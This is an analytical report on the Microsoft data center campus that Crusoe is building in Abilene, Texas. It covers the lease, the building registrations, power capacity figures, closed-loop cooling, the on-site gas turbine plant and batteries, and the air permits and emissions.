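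The speed of the deal is less impressive than it looks, because Microsoft may well have started talking to Crusoe before Oracle finally gave up. Microsoft was reportedly in advanced talks by March 11, and companies do not normally agree on a lease of this size from scratch in a couple of weeks. Nvidia was also helping Crusoe find a tenant, for its own reasons.

A bigger problem for the optimistic reading is that nobody outside the deal knows the rent. A landlord can nearly always fill a good site quickly by lowering the price. If Microsoft pays at least what Crusoe had asked of Oracle, the deal is strong evidence that space was scarce. The evidence is much weaker if Crusoe gave Microsoft a large discount because it had already begun work and needed a tenant to borrow against.

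Other sites did not fill so easily. In June 2026 Crusoe paused a 1.8 GW campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming. ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reported that Crusoe said the customer had asked for the pause, while Collins (2026), in *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan*, reported that Crusoe had failed to win customers including Google. In either case, the campus had no confirmed user. Crusoe still had contracts for 4.9 GW elsewhere, so the pause does not show that demand had collapsed.

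The closest comparison is an option Microsoft turned down on another 700 MW at a campus Nscale is building in Texas, with a planned start in late 2027, only months after Abilene. According to a Reuters report summarized by EconoTimes, Microsoft declined the option months before Nscale filed to go public in September 2026, and Nscale was still discussing the capacity with several possible customers in November.

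The two offers differed because Nscale sells computing with the chips already installed, which costs far more than an empty building and gives Microsoft less control over the equipment. Microsoft may also have thought it no longer needed the Nscale capacity once it had Abilene, though no source connects the two decisions. Still, the refusal shows that Microsoft did not accept every large site it was offered, despite its shortage.

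Microsoft's order book was 84% larger in June than a year before, but only 25% larger without OpenAI. All of the growth between March and June came from customers other than the leading AI developers. At the end of September the total was $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, practically the same as in June, even though Azure's sales were growing faster than before. Demand for computing was clearly strong, but much of the long-term demand depended on OpenAI, whose changing forecasts had reportedly dragged out the Abilene talks.

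## The two buildings and the 700 MW, 900 MW and 2.1 GW figures

Each of Microsoft's two buildings will have 738,382 square feet on one floor, about 50% more than each Oracle building on the first campus next door. Crusoe designed each Microsoft building for 336 MW of critical IT load, more than three times as much as an Oracle building. The computers could therefore draw about 455 watts per square foot, compared with 212 on the first campus.

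The floor area comes from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Building 9. Texas requires owners to register new commercial buildings so that a specialist can check whether disabled people can use them. The costs and dates in the register are the owner's estimates, and they matter little to the accessibility review.

Crusoe registered the buildings on December 17, 2025, more than three months before it announced the deal with Microsoft and while it was still negotiating with Oracle and OpenAI. The owners, Abilene DC9, LLC and Abilene DC10, LLC, use the Denver address Crusoe gave for the first campus. Microsoft does not appear in any entry. Crusoe had therefore settled the basic size of the buildings before Microsoft became involved, though it may have changed the interiors since.

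The two buildings will share a third, which the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists as a 126,425-square-foot "campus central core building" with offices and its own data hall. The new buildings have a rectangular layout instead of the first campus's angled one, and separate utility plants, according to the *Crusoe* page in Baxtel's industry directory. In June 2026, according to the department, Crusoe also registered an administration building and a warehouse for the power plant, costing $17 million.

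### The registered schedule

Crusoe registered each building twice, once for the shell (the structure, walls and roof) and once for the fit-out of the offices and data halls inside.

| Work | Registered start | Registered finish |
|---|---|---|
| Building 9, shell | February 21, 2026 | April 15, 2027 |
| Building 9, fit-out | April 15, 2026 | September 17, 2027 |
| Building 10, shell | March 11, 2026 | May 3, 2027 |
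| Building 10, fit-out | May 2, 2026 | November 11, 2027 |
| Core building, shell and fit-out | April 9, 2026 | June 18, 2027 |

In this plan, workers start fitting out each building less than two months after they start on its shell. Crusoe's target of mid-2027 for power to the first building is compatible with this schedule, because it falls after Building 9's shell is due to be finished and before its fit-out is. Epoch AI projects that the first building will be operational on September 17, 2027, but it took that date from the register, so its projection is not independent evidence.

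Crusoe's filings for the first campus suggest that such dates are not very reliable. Crusoe registered March 21, 2026, as the finish date for both Building 3's shell and its fit-out, but Epoch AI did not yet count the building as operational three days later. For Building 7, the fit-out was due to finish in June 2026 and the shell in December, which can't both be right. The dates mainly show what Crusoe planned in late 2025.

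### What the $6.3 billion covers

Crusoe put the cost of Buildings 9 and 10 at $6.3 billion each. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists the same amount for Building 10's fit-out, and Zabalist's *Abilene Building 9*, a commercial copy of the department's register, lists it for Building 9's. The $180 million figure for the core building also appears twice.

Crusoe probably entered the full cost of each building on both the shell and interior forms, since the two costs are unlikely to match exactly for all three buildings. That would make the total about $12.8 billion. Zabalist adds up all six entries and lists $25.56 billion of projects for the owner.

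That inflated sum is very close to Epoch AI's $25.5 billion estimate for the campus, but the resemblance seems accidental. Epoch AI's estimate includes the chips. Its estimates for both Abilene campuses work out at about $38 million per megawatt of critical IT load, so it probably multiplied the new campus's power by a standard cost.

The new buildings look far more expensive per megawatt than the first campus when their registrations are compared. Crusoe registered $292 million for the shell of Building 3 and $384 million for the fit-out. Because these sums differ, it makes sense to add them, which gives about $6.6 million per megawatt. Building 9 comes to almost $19 million per megawatt.

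However, the older registrations must leave out much of the cost. Eight buildings at Building 3's registered cost would total $5.4 billion, while the joint venture that owns the first campus is worth $15 billion. That is about $18 million per megawatt, close to Building 9's registered cost per megawatt. The most likely explanation is that Crusoe left most of the electrical and cooling equipment out of the old figures and included it in the new ones. If so, Microsoft's buildings may cost about the same per megawatt as Oracle's.

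Crusoe's registered costs also vary between sites. In the fall of 2026 it registered two slightly larger buildings in Jayton, Texas, at a combined $4.8 billion, according to Baxtel. That is less than 40% of the figure for the Abilene pair. The Jayton buildings may hold less equipment, or Crusoe may again have included different items in the cost.

### How the capacity figures fit together

Between Bloomberg's report and Crusoe's announcement three days later, the project seemed to grow from roughly 700 MW to 900 MW.

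The two figures almost certainly measure different things. Bloomberg's sources did not explain the 700 MW figure, but it is probably the critical IT load of the two buildings, which is 336 MW each or 672 MW in total, rounded up. The core building's data hall might account for some of the remaining 28 MW, though Crusoe has not given it a power figure. The 700 MW is unlikely to be the site's total power, because the two buildings would draw about 810 to 870 MW at full load at the PUE of 1.2 to 1.3 that Crusoe aims for.

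The 900 MW figure is the power plant's generating capacity, though Crusoe also uses it for the size of the whole campus. That capacity is slightly more than the buildings should need, and whether it leaves enough in reserve depends on the plant's equipment.

Crusoe adds the 900 MW to the first campus's 1.2 GW to get 2.1 GW of "total capacity" for all ten buildings. This combines a figure that matches the size of a grid connection with the capacity of a power plant. The total also leaves out the first campus's own gas plant of about 350 MW, so it isn't a full count of the power available at Abilene.

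| | First campus | Microsoft campus | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only (critical IT load) | 824 MW | 672 MW | 1,496 MW |
| Expected draw at full load | 990–1,070 MW | 810–870 MW | 1,800–1,940 MW |
| Capacity as Crusoe gives it | 1,200 MW | 900 MW | 2,100 MW |

O'Brien's Associated Press story misreported the total as "2.1 gigawatts of computing capacity". The computers in all ten buildings will have about 1.5 GW, so the phrase overstates their power by 40%. The rest of the 2.1 GW is for cooling, electrical losses and spare capacity.

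The first campus's share of that 1.5 GW is well supported. According to Epoch AI, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six of the eight buildings represented 618 MW, or 75% of the total. That is 103 MW per building, the same as Crusoe's earlier figure. Oracle evidently measures its capacity by the computers rather than the grid connection.

The difference matters most when people rank data centers. The largest in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 MW for its computers. The 2.1 GW figure would make the finished Abilene site look almost 70% larger than Colossus 2. By power for computers alone, Abilene would be about 20% larger, and it would be two data centers with different tenants. Microsoft's part alone would be about as large as Meta's Prometheus, at 676 MW.

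### Cooling without evaporation

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat. An ordinary rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator, uses 3 to 10 kilowatts (kW), according to *2.3 Power and Cooling Requirements*, a study guide for data center engineers by ziash. Fans can remove that much heat. The same guide gives about 120 kW for a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia's planning documents allow up to 227 kW for a Vera Rubin rack, as much heat as 150 household space heaters produce.

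Air can't carry away the heat from a 227 kW rack at any practical speed. If the air warmed by 15°C, the rack would need about 12.5 cubic meters of it every second. With the same temperature rise, less than 4 liters of water a second would be enough, because water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Vera Rubin racks are cooled entirely by liquid and have no fans, according to a technical analysis by manishklach.

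Crusoe describes the new campus's system only as "closed-loop non-evaporative liquid cooling". Nvidia's documents describe how such a system cools Vera Rubin racks. Liquid absorbs heat from the chips and carries it to a heat exchanger called a coolant distribution unit. There the heat passes, without the liquids mixing, into a second loop that serves the whole building. This loop carries the heat to outdoor equipment, and the cooled liquid returns. A separate, colder loop cools the air for equipment that still needs it.

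A data center's outdoor cooling equipment determines how much water it uses. Many data centers use cooling towers, which remove heat by evaporating some of the water. Data centers that liquid-cool their chips can use towers too. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's design for the same racks, includes them. If Microsoft's buildings shed all 672 MW by evaporation, they would lose roughly 24 million liters (6 million gallons) of water a day at full load, which would be a serious problem in a dry part of Texas.

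A non-evaporative system instead blows outside air over sealed pipes of liquid, like a car radiator. This works only while the air is cooler than the liquid. Nvidia designed Vera Rubin to accept liquid as warm as 45°C (113°F), but on a 38°C afternoon in Abilene the air is only 7°C cooler than that, so chillers have to do some of the cooling by refrigeration. Nvidia expects a site in Arizona to need chillers in the hottest weather and one in Ireland to need only a little extra cooling at the height of summer. Abilene's cooling needs are presumably closer to those of the Arizona site.

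Crusoe therefore saves water but uses more electricity, and electricity demand peaks on the hottest days. Epoch AI adds that closed-loop cooling probably makes a data center more expensive to build.

A closed cooling system still uses some water. Converge Digest's *1.2GW AI Campus in Abilene Moves to Phase Two* called the first campus's cooling "zero-water", which is true only of evaporation. Crusoe has to fill the pipes at the start, top them up after leaks and repairs, and replace the liquid if its quality declines. Staff also need water for kitchens and toilets. These uses should be small compared with what cooling towers would evaporate, but Crusoe's announcement gives no volumes.

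### How many racks 672 MW could run

A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 AI chips. If all 672 MW went to racks drawing 227 kW each, the two buildings could run about 2,960 racks, or 213,000 chips.

The campus could not run that many racks at full power, because the 672 MW must also supply network switches and storage. Supermicro allows 5 MW for a group of 16 racks with their supporting equipment, or about 313 kW per rack. On that basis the campus could run about 2,150 racks, with 155,000 chips. This estimate may be too low, since Supermicro does not make clear whether its 5 MW includes cooling.

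The estimates can be checked against Oracle's buildings, each of which can hold up to 50,000 "NVL72s", according to Converge Digest. An NVL72 is a full rack of 72 chips, but the figure must refer to chips, because 50,000 racks would need about 6 GW. At 103 MW for 50,000 chips, each rack gets about 148 kW, roughly a quarter more than the rack itself uses. Allowing the same extra quarter for Vera Rubin racks gives about 2,400 racks and 172,000 chips in Microsoft's buildings, which is probably the best of the three estimates.

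Microsoft could fit in more chips by running each at lower power. Nvidia claims its design and power-management software can raise the number of chips at a site by up to 40%.

Rack supply should not be an obstacle. The Korean news story *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. At that rate, Nvidia would need two to three months to make enough for the whole campus. Microsoft's Azure was already running some of these racks elsewhere by November 2026, according to TMTPost's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*.

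Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's campus, with Rubin chips, will have the computing power of about 1.48 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. It projects about 1 million for the first campus, which has more electrical power but uses Blackwell chips. Megawatts are therefore a poor guide to computing power when the chips differ. Building 10 is due to be ready in November 2027, and by then Nvidia will probably be selling something newer than Rubin, so the number of racks and the computing power could both change again.

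## How the on-site power plant is meant to work

Crusoe has published very little about the plant that will power Microsoft's buildings. In March 2026, it promised 900 MW of "dedicated energy" from on-site generators paired with batteries, but did not specify the fuel, the machines or the size of the batteries. Permit filings and equipment orders suggest that the plant will burn natural gas, probably in several dozen small turbines of a type already installed next door.

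### From gas to chips

Crusoe has not released an electrical diagram of the campus, but gas-powered data centers usually work in much the same way. A pipeline delivers the gas and a compressor raises its pressure. The turbine burns the gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft that drives a generator. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust then goes up the stack. A combined-cycle plant takes longer to build, but it uses the exhaust to make steam for another turbine and generates roughly 50% more electricity from the same gas.

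The electricity leaves the generators at medium voltage, meaning thousands or tens of thousands of volts. Carrying 900 MW at 480 volts, a common level in large American buildings, would require about 1.1 million amperes and impractically thick cables. At 34,500 volts, the current is only about 15,000 amperes.

Large switches and circuit breakers combine the generators' output and send it to the buildings. The main batteries probably connect at this point, since Crusoe calls them an "MV BESS" (medium-voltage battery energy storage system). Inside the buildings, transformers lower the voltage, and power supplies turn the alternating current into the direct current that chips need.

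### Why the plant needs batteries

An ordinary data center runs thousands of unrelated jobs, so its total power demand changes slowly. Training a large AI model is a single job that all the chips work on in step. They calculate, then exchange results over the network before any can continue. Power use across the whole cluster drops while they wait and jumps when they resume, which can happen every few seconds. Demand falls further when the job saves its progress or crashes.

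A power plant's output has to match demand from moment to moment. If demand suddenly falls, the turbines get more fuel than they need and speed up, which raises the frequency of the current above the American standard of 60 cycles per second. If demand jumps, the turbines slow down and the frequency drops. Control systems correct the fuel supply within seconds, but a big enough swing can push the frequency outside safe limits before then, and the generators shut down to prevent damage.

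A large grid can absorb such swings much more easily than a plant that powers only this campus. If the computers' demand at Microsoft's campus fell by 30%, the drop would be about 200 MW. That is around 0.2% of ERCOT's peak demand in 2025, but it would be about a quarter of the campus's total load, equal to the output of six turbines.

A battery can respond in a fraction of a second. It charges when the computers use less than the turbines produce and discharges when they use more, so the turbines can run at a nearly constant output. The battery has to deliver a lot of power but little energy, since supplying 200 MW for ten seconds uses less than 0.6 megawatt-hours, about what eight electric cars can store.

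The battery can also cover for a broken turbine while another starts. GE Vernova, an American maker of power equipment, says the model Crusoe has ordered can start in five minutes. In that time, the battery would have to supply less than 3 megawatt-hours to replace one turbine, or about 70 megawatt-hours to run the whole campus.

Batteries matter even more if Crusoe runs the plant the way it intends to run one at a campus for Google in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. According to Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus*, Crusoe told regulators that the turbines there would run only at full load and that some would be switched off when it needed less power. Turbines already at full load cannot produce more when demand jumps. Cleanview estimates that the Google campus will have about 1 GW of battery storage and 933 MW of gas turbines. If Crusoe uses a similar ratio in Abilene, the batteries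 there could briefly supply about as much power as the plant.

Three days before it announced the Microsoft campus, Crusoe announced an agreement for 12 gigawatt-hours of iron-air batteries from Form Energy. These batteries release their energy over days, so they could help during a long interruption in the gas supply but are poorly suited to power swings that last seconds.

Crusoe's newer gas engines, ordered in June 2026, come with stabilizing equipment from Piller Power Systems to counteract rapid changes in demand, according to Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026).

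### The plant already on the first campus

The best guide to Crusoe's plans is the gas plant it built for the first campus. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues the plant's air permits. Its *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182267 lists five simple-cycle GE LM2500 turbines of 34.1 MW each. The draft in TCEQ's *Federal Operating Permit* adds five Titan 350 turbines, which Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines makes. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station*, a page in the nonprofit's database of power plants, gives a total capacity of 360.5 MW. The GE turbines account for 170.5 MW of that, which leaves 38 MW for each Titan.

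An LM2500 is an aeroderivative turbine, one whose design comes from a jet engine. It is light and starts quickly, and GE Vernova delivers it mostly assembled. Much larger turbines produce cheaper electricity, but they take longer to install, and the plant loses far more power at once if one shuts down.

Satellite images show that Crusoe took 13 months, from December 2024 to January 2026, to clear the land and build the plant, according to Cleanview. Business Insider's *An on-site natural gas plant will help power Stargate's first data center* (2025) put the cost at about half a billion dollars, or about $1.4 million per megawatt.

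The draft permit also lists 62 emergency diesel generators, with a combined capacity of about 170 MW. None of this equipment is meant to supply the public. The draft permit exempts the turbines from one federal rule because they do not sell electricity to a utility.

### The evidence for gas at the new plant

Crusoe has applied to TCEQ for another permit at the same address. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for permit 182126 describes more generating equipment "for onsite consumption in data center buildings". It does not name a fuel, but the equipment must burn one because it will have catalysts to clean its exhaust.

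Global Energy Monitor takes the missing details from a longer version of the application, listing 1,398 MW of gas turbines planned for 2027, with the models given as "LM2500/ Aero DT35". Floodlight, an environmental news outlet, counts 41 turbines in its investigation *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. That is 34.1 MW per turbine, the same as the GE turbines next door. The DT35 is probably another company's version of the LM2500, since Crusoe plans to use the similarly named DT46 at the Google campus, and its manufacturer, Dynamis, bases that model on a larger GE turbine.

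The application does not name Microsoft. The main evidence connecting it to Microsoft's campus is that Epoch AI cites an air permit application "for the buildings" that contains their blueprints. The planned 2027 start also matches. Given this evidence and the plant next door, the power plant will almost certainly burn gas and very likely use turbines. Crusoe could still change the model or number of machines.

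### Crusoe's orders for turbines and engines

Crusoe ordered 10 LM2500 turbines in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, according to GE Vernova (2025), which put their total capacity at nearly 1 GW but did not name the sites. Cleanview suggests that most or all of these turbines could be for Abilene, because together with the Titans they come to about 1.2 GW, the planned size of the first campus.

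That match is probably a coincidence, since the first campus already has a grid connection of about 1.2 GW and Crusoe built only five GE turbines there. The timing fits the Microsoft site better, because Crusoe placed the larger order around the time it began discussing the expansion with Oracle and OpenAI. If the five installed turbines came from that order, 24 were left, totaling 818 MW. Even if Crusoe sent all 24 to Abilene, it would need at least three more to reach 900 MW, which may be why it also listed the DT35 in its application.

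The June 2026 order with Bergen Engines, a maker of large piston engines, is less likely to be for Abilene. It consists of a 438 MW contract and a letter of intent for another 310 MW. The contract covers 27 engines of 12.5 MW and 20 of 5 MW. Power Online reports that Bergen will deliver them through 2027 to several Crusoe sites in the United States, but it doesn't name the sites.

Piston engines usually burn less gas per megawatt-hour than small simple-cycle turbines and lose less power in hot weather, so they would suit the job in some ways. But the Abilene permit application is for turbines, which have different emissions, so Crusoe would probably have to revise it to use engines. The engines seem more likely to go to other Crusoe campuses.

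### How much margin 900 MW leaves

Crusoe needs 27 turbines of 34.1 MW each for a 900 MW plant. They would produce 921 MW; 26 would fall short at 887 MW.

The computers will use 672 MW, and cooling and electrical losses will take up most of the other 228 MW. That leaves between 25 and 95 MW, less than the output of three turbines.

Summer heat could eliminate even that margin. Hot air is thinner, so a turbine takes in less of it and produces less power. Manufacturers rate turbines at 15°C (59°F). A small aeroderivative turbine might lose 15% of its output on a 38°C (100°F) afternoon, when the data center's chillers need the most electricity. Abilene's altitude of more than 500 meters reduces output a little further. Operators can recover much of the loss by cooling the air before it enters the turbine, though this cooling uses electricity or water.

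The table compares a plant of 27 turbines with the 41-turbine plant in the permit application. It assumes that each turbine is rated at 34.1 MW at 15°C and loses 15% of that output in hot weather, with no cooling of the incoming air.

| | 27 turbines | 41 turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Rated output | 921 MW | 1,398 MW |
| Output on a hot afternoon | 783 MW | 1,188 MW |
| Hot afternoon, two turbines out of service | 725 MW | 1,130 MW |
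| Expected draw at full load | 810–870 MW | 810–870 MW |

Even with every turbine working, a plant of 27 turbines could not run the campus alone at full load on a hot afternoon. It would need power from the grid, a lower load in summer or a way to cool the air entering the turbines.

The application for 41 turbines makes more sense if Crusoe wants the campus to be self-sufficient. On a hot afternoon, 31 turbines would produce about 900 MW, and the other ten could be under repair or on standby. Crusoe may therefore be using 900 MW to mean the power it can count on and 1,398 MW to mean the turbines' combined rating.

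Alternatively, Crusoe may have requested permission for more turbines than it will build, to avoid applying again later. Some of the turbines might also serve the first campus. With all 51 turbines, old and new, Crusoe would have about 1,760 MW at Abilene, a little less than all ten buildings would draw at full load. At the Google campus, however, Crusoe's 933 MW figure is the total rating of the 20 turbines. If Crusoe counts the same way in Abilene, the 900 MW plant would have little spare capacity.

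### Main supply, bridge or backup

An on-site plant can power a data center all the time, only until the grid connection is ready, or only when the grid fails. Crusoe's announcement doesn't make clear which of these it plans. The phrase "dedicated energy" suggests that the plant will be the main supply, while "grid resilience" suggests that the campus will have some relationship with the public grid, though it could also mean only that Microsoft's buildings will not strain the grid.

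Most of the evidence suggests that the plant is meant to be the main power supply for Microsoft's buildings rather than a backup. The first campus's grid connection has far too little spare capacity for these buildings, and Crusoe has not announced a new connection for them. Global Energy Monitor does not classify the new turbines as backup, but it does not classify the old ones as backup either.

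The emissions in the permit application also imply that Crusoe wants permission to run the new turbines nearly all the time. A turbine's sulfur dioxide emissions depend largely on how much fuel it burns. If the 41 turbines account for nearly all the sulfur dioxide in Crusoe's application, it allows each one 5.7 tons a year. The application for the five GE turbines next door, which covers a full year of operation, lists 5.4 tons each.

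However, a permit for continuous use does not prove that the plant is meant to run continuously. According to Floodlight, the ten turbines on the first campus also have such permits, but Crusoe says it will use them only for backup. Thermal images from late March 2026 show one of them running, which is consistent with either backup use or testing.

Crusoe has a precedent for a data center that runs entirely on its own gas plant. At the Google campus, four buildings use the public grid and two have no grid connection, according to Cleanview. The campus has 173 diesel generators to back up the grid-connected buildings and ten more that serve only to restart the gas plant after a complete shutdown. Microsoft's campus, with two large buildings and a gas plant of almost the same capacity, closely resembles the off-grid part of that site. Google told Cleanview that it had not signed a contract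 to buy the gas plant's power, so even that arrangement is not final.

The number of diesel generators at Abilene is consistent with this. Floodlight counts only 18 in the new application, too few to run two buildings of 336 MW each. Global Energy Monitor puts the new diesels at 190.9 MW. That would make each one more than 10 MW, over three times the size of the largest on the first campus, so the figure may include the 62 older generators. Either way, the turbines would have to provide most of their own backup.

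A few diesel generators would also be enough if the turbines were backup for a grid connection, as Crusoe (2025) described the turbines on the first campus. But those turbines can cover only about a third of that campus's load. A backup plant for Microsoft's entire load would cost far more, and would be a strange choice if the grid could already supply the campus.

The plant could still become a backup later. Some developers plan for this from the start. Oil and Gas Watch describes a Texas project by ERock in which 3,428 gas engines would supply "bridge power" to a large customer, possibly a data center. Once the customer had a grid connection, the engines would provide backup, and their power would be sold to the grid when demand was high.

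For the first year or two, the plant will probably be the main power supply for Microsoft's campus, perhaps with a little grid power to help start it or cover repairs. If ERCOT eventually gave the campus a large connection, Crusoe could use cheap wind power from the grid when it was available and run the turbines when prices rose. It could also take the campus off the grid during an emergency, which would justify talk of "grid resilience".

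### Building a plant instead of waiting for the grid

The main advantage of on-site power is speed. In its account of the order, GE Vernova claims that workers can install one of Crusoe's turbines in as little as two weeks. The foundations, pipes and electrical equipment take much longer, but 13 months for the first plant was still fast. A new grid connection might have depended on power lines that neither Crusoe nor Microsoft controls.

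Other Texas developers make the same argument. Pacifico Energy plans a private grid of gas, solar and batteries that will start in the first half of 2027 and grow to more than 5 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The company promises not to burden the public grid or raise Texans' electricity costs. It has an interest in saying so, and a large new buyer of gas can still raise the price that other power plants pay for it.

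On-site plants also face delays. Turbines can be hard to get, and the 41-turbine plant needs a slower kind of air permit than the first plant did. The 13 months therefore do not show how long Crusoe will need this time.

Cost is the main argument against this design. At the first plant's price per megawatt, 900 MW of turbines would cost about $1.3 billion and 1,398 MW about $1.9 billion. Crusoe would have to pay for its own spare turbines and batteries, whereas grid customers share the cost of backup. If it later added a full grid connection, it would have to pay for two power systems.

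Simple-cycle turbines also use a lot of fuel. A turbine of this size needs roughly 9.3 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make a megawatt-hour. Running the campus at full load would take about 190 million cubic feet of gas a day, and each $1 increase in the price per million Btu would add about $70 million to the yearly fuel bill. A combined-cycle plant would use about a third less gas, but inefficiency matters less in West Texas, which often has more gas than its pipelines can carry away.

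Microsoft may be willing to pay extra for power if it can open the campus earlier. The plant would account for only about 5% to 8% of the $25.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates the whole campus will cost, and most of the rest is for buildings and chips that earn nothing without electricity. The case for paying extra is strongest while computing is scarce. Over a 15-year lease, the fuel bill will become more important relative to the early opening.

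The plant's reliability is harder to judge. A grid draws on hundreds of power plants, so it can lose one without most customers noticing. Crusoe's plant would have dozens of turbines, and if it had 27, losing one would remove only about 4% of its capacity. But a single fault in the control system or the gas supply could stop them all. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, wells and gas-processing equipment failed across the state, and many power plants ran short of fuel when people needed heating.

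Stored diesel can reduce this risk. The association that owns the first campus's plant applied to run each of the five GE turbines on diesel for up to 200 hours a year, and the draft permit lists a 40,000-barrel diesel tank. If the tank is for those turbines, it could run them for about six days. A tank that size would run Microsoft's campus for little more than a day. The turbines in GE Vernova's order can burn gas or diesel, but Global Energy Monitor lists only gas for the new turbines, so Microsoft's buildings may be more exposed to a pipeline failure than Oracle's.

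The safest design would combine the plant with a full grid connection, since the two are unlikely to fail together except in extreme weather. A campus that relies on the plant alone can start earlier but loses that protection. Microsoft can limit the damage from an outage by using the campus for training rather than customer services, because an interrupted training job can restart from its last saved copy, while customers notice immediately when a service they are using stops.

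### Microsoft's larger gas project with Chevron

Three months after the Abilene announcement, Microsoft signed its 20-year agreement with Chevron for power from a gas plant near Pecos, about 200 miles farther west. The Pecos plant will have a capacity of 2.67 GW, almost three times the Abilene plant's, according to Сизов (2026) in *Microsoft і Chevron планують побудувати один з найбільших проектів центрів обробки даних*.

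Pattanaik also calls Chevron's electricity "dedicated," and there the word clearly means the data center's regular supply. Crusoe may have meant something else by it, but the Chevron deal shows that Microsoft is willing to rely on private gas plants for decades.

Different companies carry the risk of running the two plants. Near Pecos, Microsoft has a separate contract with a gas producer that can plan around a 20-year sale. In Abilene, Crusoe is developing both the buildings and the plant. If the plant is late, the buildings will be of little use to Microsoft even if they are ready on time.

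Chevron also chose different machines. Сизов reports that two large GE Vernova turbines will produce most of the electricity and smaller machines from Solar Turbines the rest. Two looks too few. Crusoe once planned to get 4.5 GW from seven large GE Vernova turbines that Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 had acquired, according to Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI*. At that rate, two would supply only about 1.3 GW, or half the capacity of the plant near Pecos. Сизов may be describing the plant's first stage.

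Each large turbine would produce about as much power as 19 of the small ones in Abilene. Large turbines normally use less fuel per megawatt-hour, which matters a great deal over 20 years. But a breakdown is much more serious, because the plant can lose hundreds of megawatts at once and needs an equally large reserve. Crusoe's small turbines make more sense for a campus that has to open in mid-2027, since Crusoe can first install enough for one building and add the rest as it finishes the other.

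## Air permits, emissions and effects on Abilene

A company needs permission from TCEQ before building a new source of air pollution in Texas. In 2024, Crusoe got permission for the first campus's ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators through two kinds of minor permit, "permits by rule" and "standard permits". TCEQ writes the conditions for these in advance, and an applicant only has to show that its equipment meets them. According to Floodlight, these permits require no environmental study, public notice or comment period.

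Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Floodlight that states normally use permits by rule "for small things that happen a lot", such as dry cleaners and gas stations. The Abilene equipment may emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases and 1,000 tons of other pollutants a year.

A plant this size can count as minor because the limits apply to each pollutant separately. In most of Texas, a simple-cycle gas plant needs a major permit if it could emit 250 tons or more of any one pollutant in a year. A plant could therefore emit 240 tons each of five pollutants, 1,200 tons in all, and still be minor. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that greenhouse gases cannot make a plant major by themselves.

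Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) identifies at least 38 Texas data centers with minor permits for on-site power. For more than half of them, applicants gave TCEQ estimates of nitrogen oxide emissions that were just low enough to avoid a fuller review. The estimate for one in Whitney was 249.1 tons.

*Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), a consultant's filing about the first Abilene plant, lists the site as a major source of three pollutants. "Major" here refers to the federal operating permit, which has a threshold of 100 tons, lower than the one for construction permits. A site can therefore need a major operating permit even if it needed only minor permits for construction.

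### The application for 41 more turbines

In 2025 Crusoe applied for a major permit, number 182126, to add 41 turbines and 18 diesel generators. To get a major permit, a company must use the best available pollution controls and show that the air nearby will still meet federal standards. The public can comment before the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) decides.

The table compares the yearly emissions Crusoe first proposed, as listed in TCEQ's summary, with those in a separate application for the five GE turbines on the first campus.

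| Pollutant, tons a year | 41 turbines and 18 generators | Five existing GE turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides (NOx) | 760 | 78 |
| Carbon monoxide (CO) | 870 | 83 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 816 | 116 |
| Particles up to 10 micrometers (PM10) | 451 | 44 |
| of which up to 2.5 micrometers (PM2.5) | 313 | 44 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 234 | 27 |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 50 | 7 |

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone. PM2.5 is fine enough to get deep into the lungs and enter the bloodstream. The hazardous pollutants from a gas turbine are mostly formaldehyde, and 50 tons is twice the federal threshold for a major source of such pollutants.

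Crusoe plans to clean the exhaust with selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides, and an oxidation catalyst. In selective catalytic reduction, the operator sprays ammonia into the hot exhaust, and the ammonia and nitrogen oxides react on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water vapor. The oxidation catalyst works much like the catalytic converter in a car, turning carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Both catalysts have to be hot to work well, so a turbine emits more of these pollutants in its first minutes of running. The catalysts do little to reduce fine particles and don't remove carbon dioxide.

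Some of the ammonia also escapes, and it can form fine particles in the air. According to TCEQ, the five existing turbines could emit 116 tons of ammonia a year. At the same rate, 41 turbines would emit about 950 tons a year, which is more than their nitrogen oxide emissions. TCEQ's summary of the larger application does not list ammonia.

Those five turbines have the same two kinds of catalyst, even though Crusoe built them under minor permits. They could emit about 2.0 tons a year per megawatt of the pollutants in the table, excluding the hazardous ones, compared with about 2.2 tons for the new plant as Crusoe first proposed it. The new plant's total includes diesel generators, so the two sets of turbines may be about equally clean, but Crusoe did not initially offer lower emission rates in return for a major permit.

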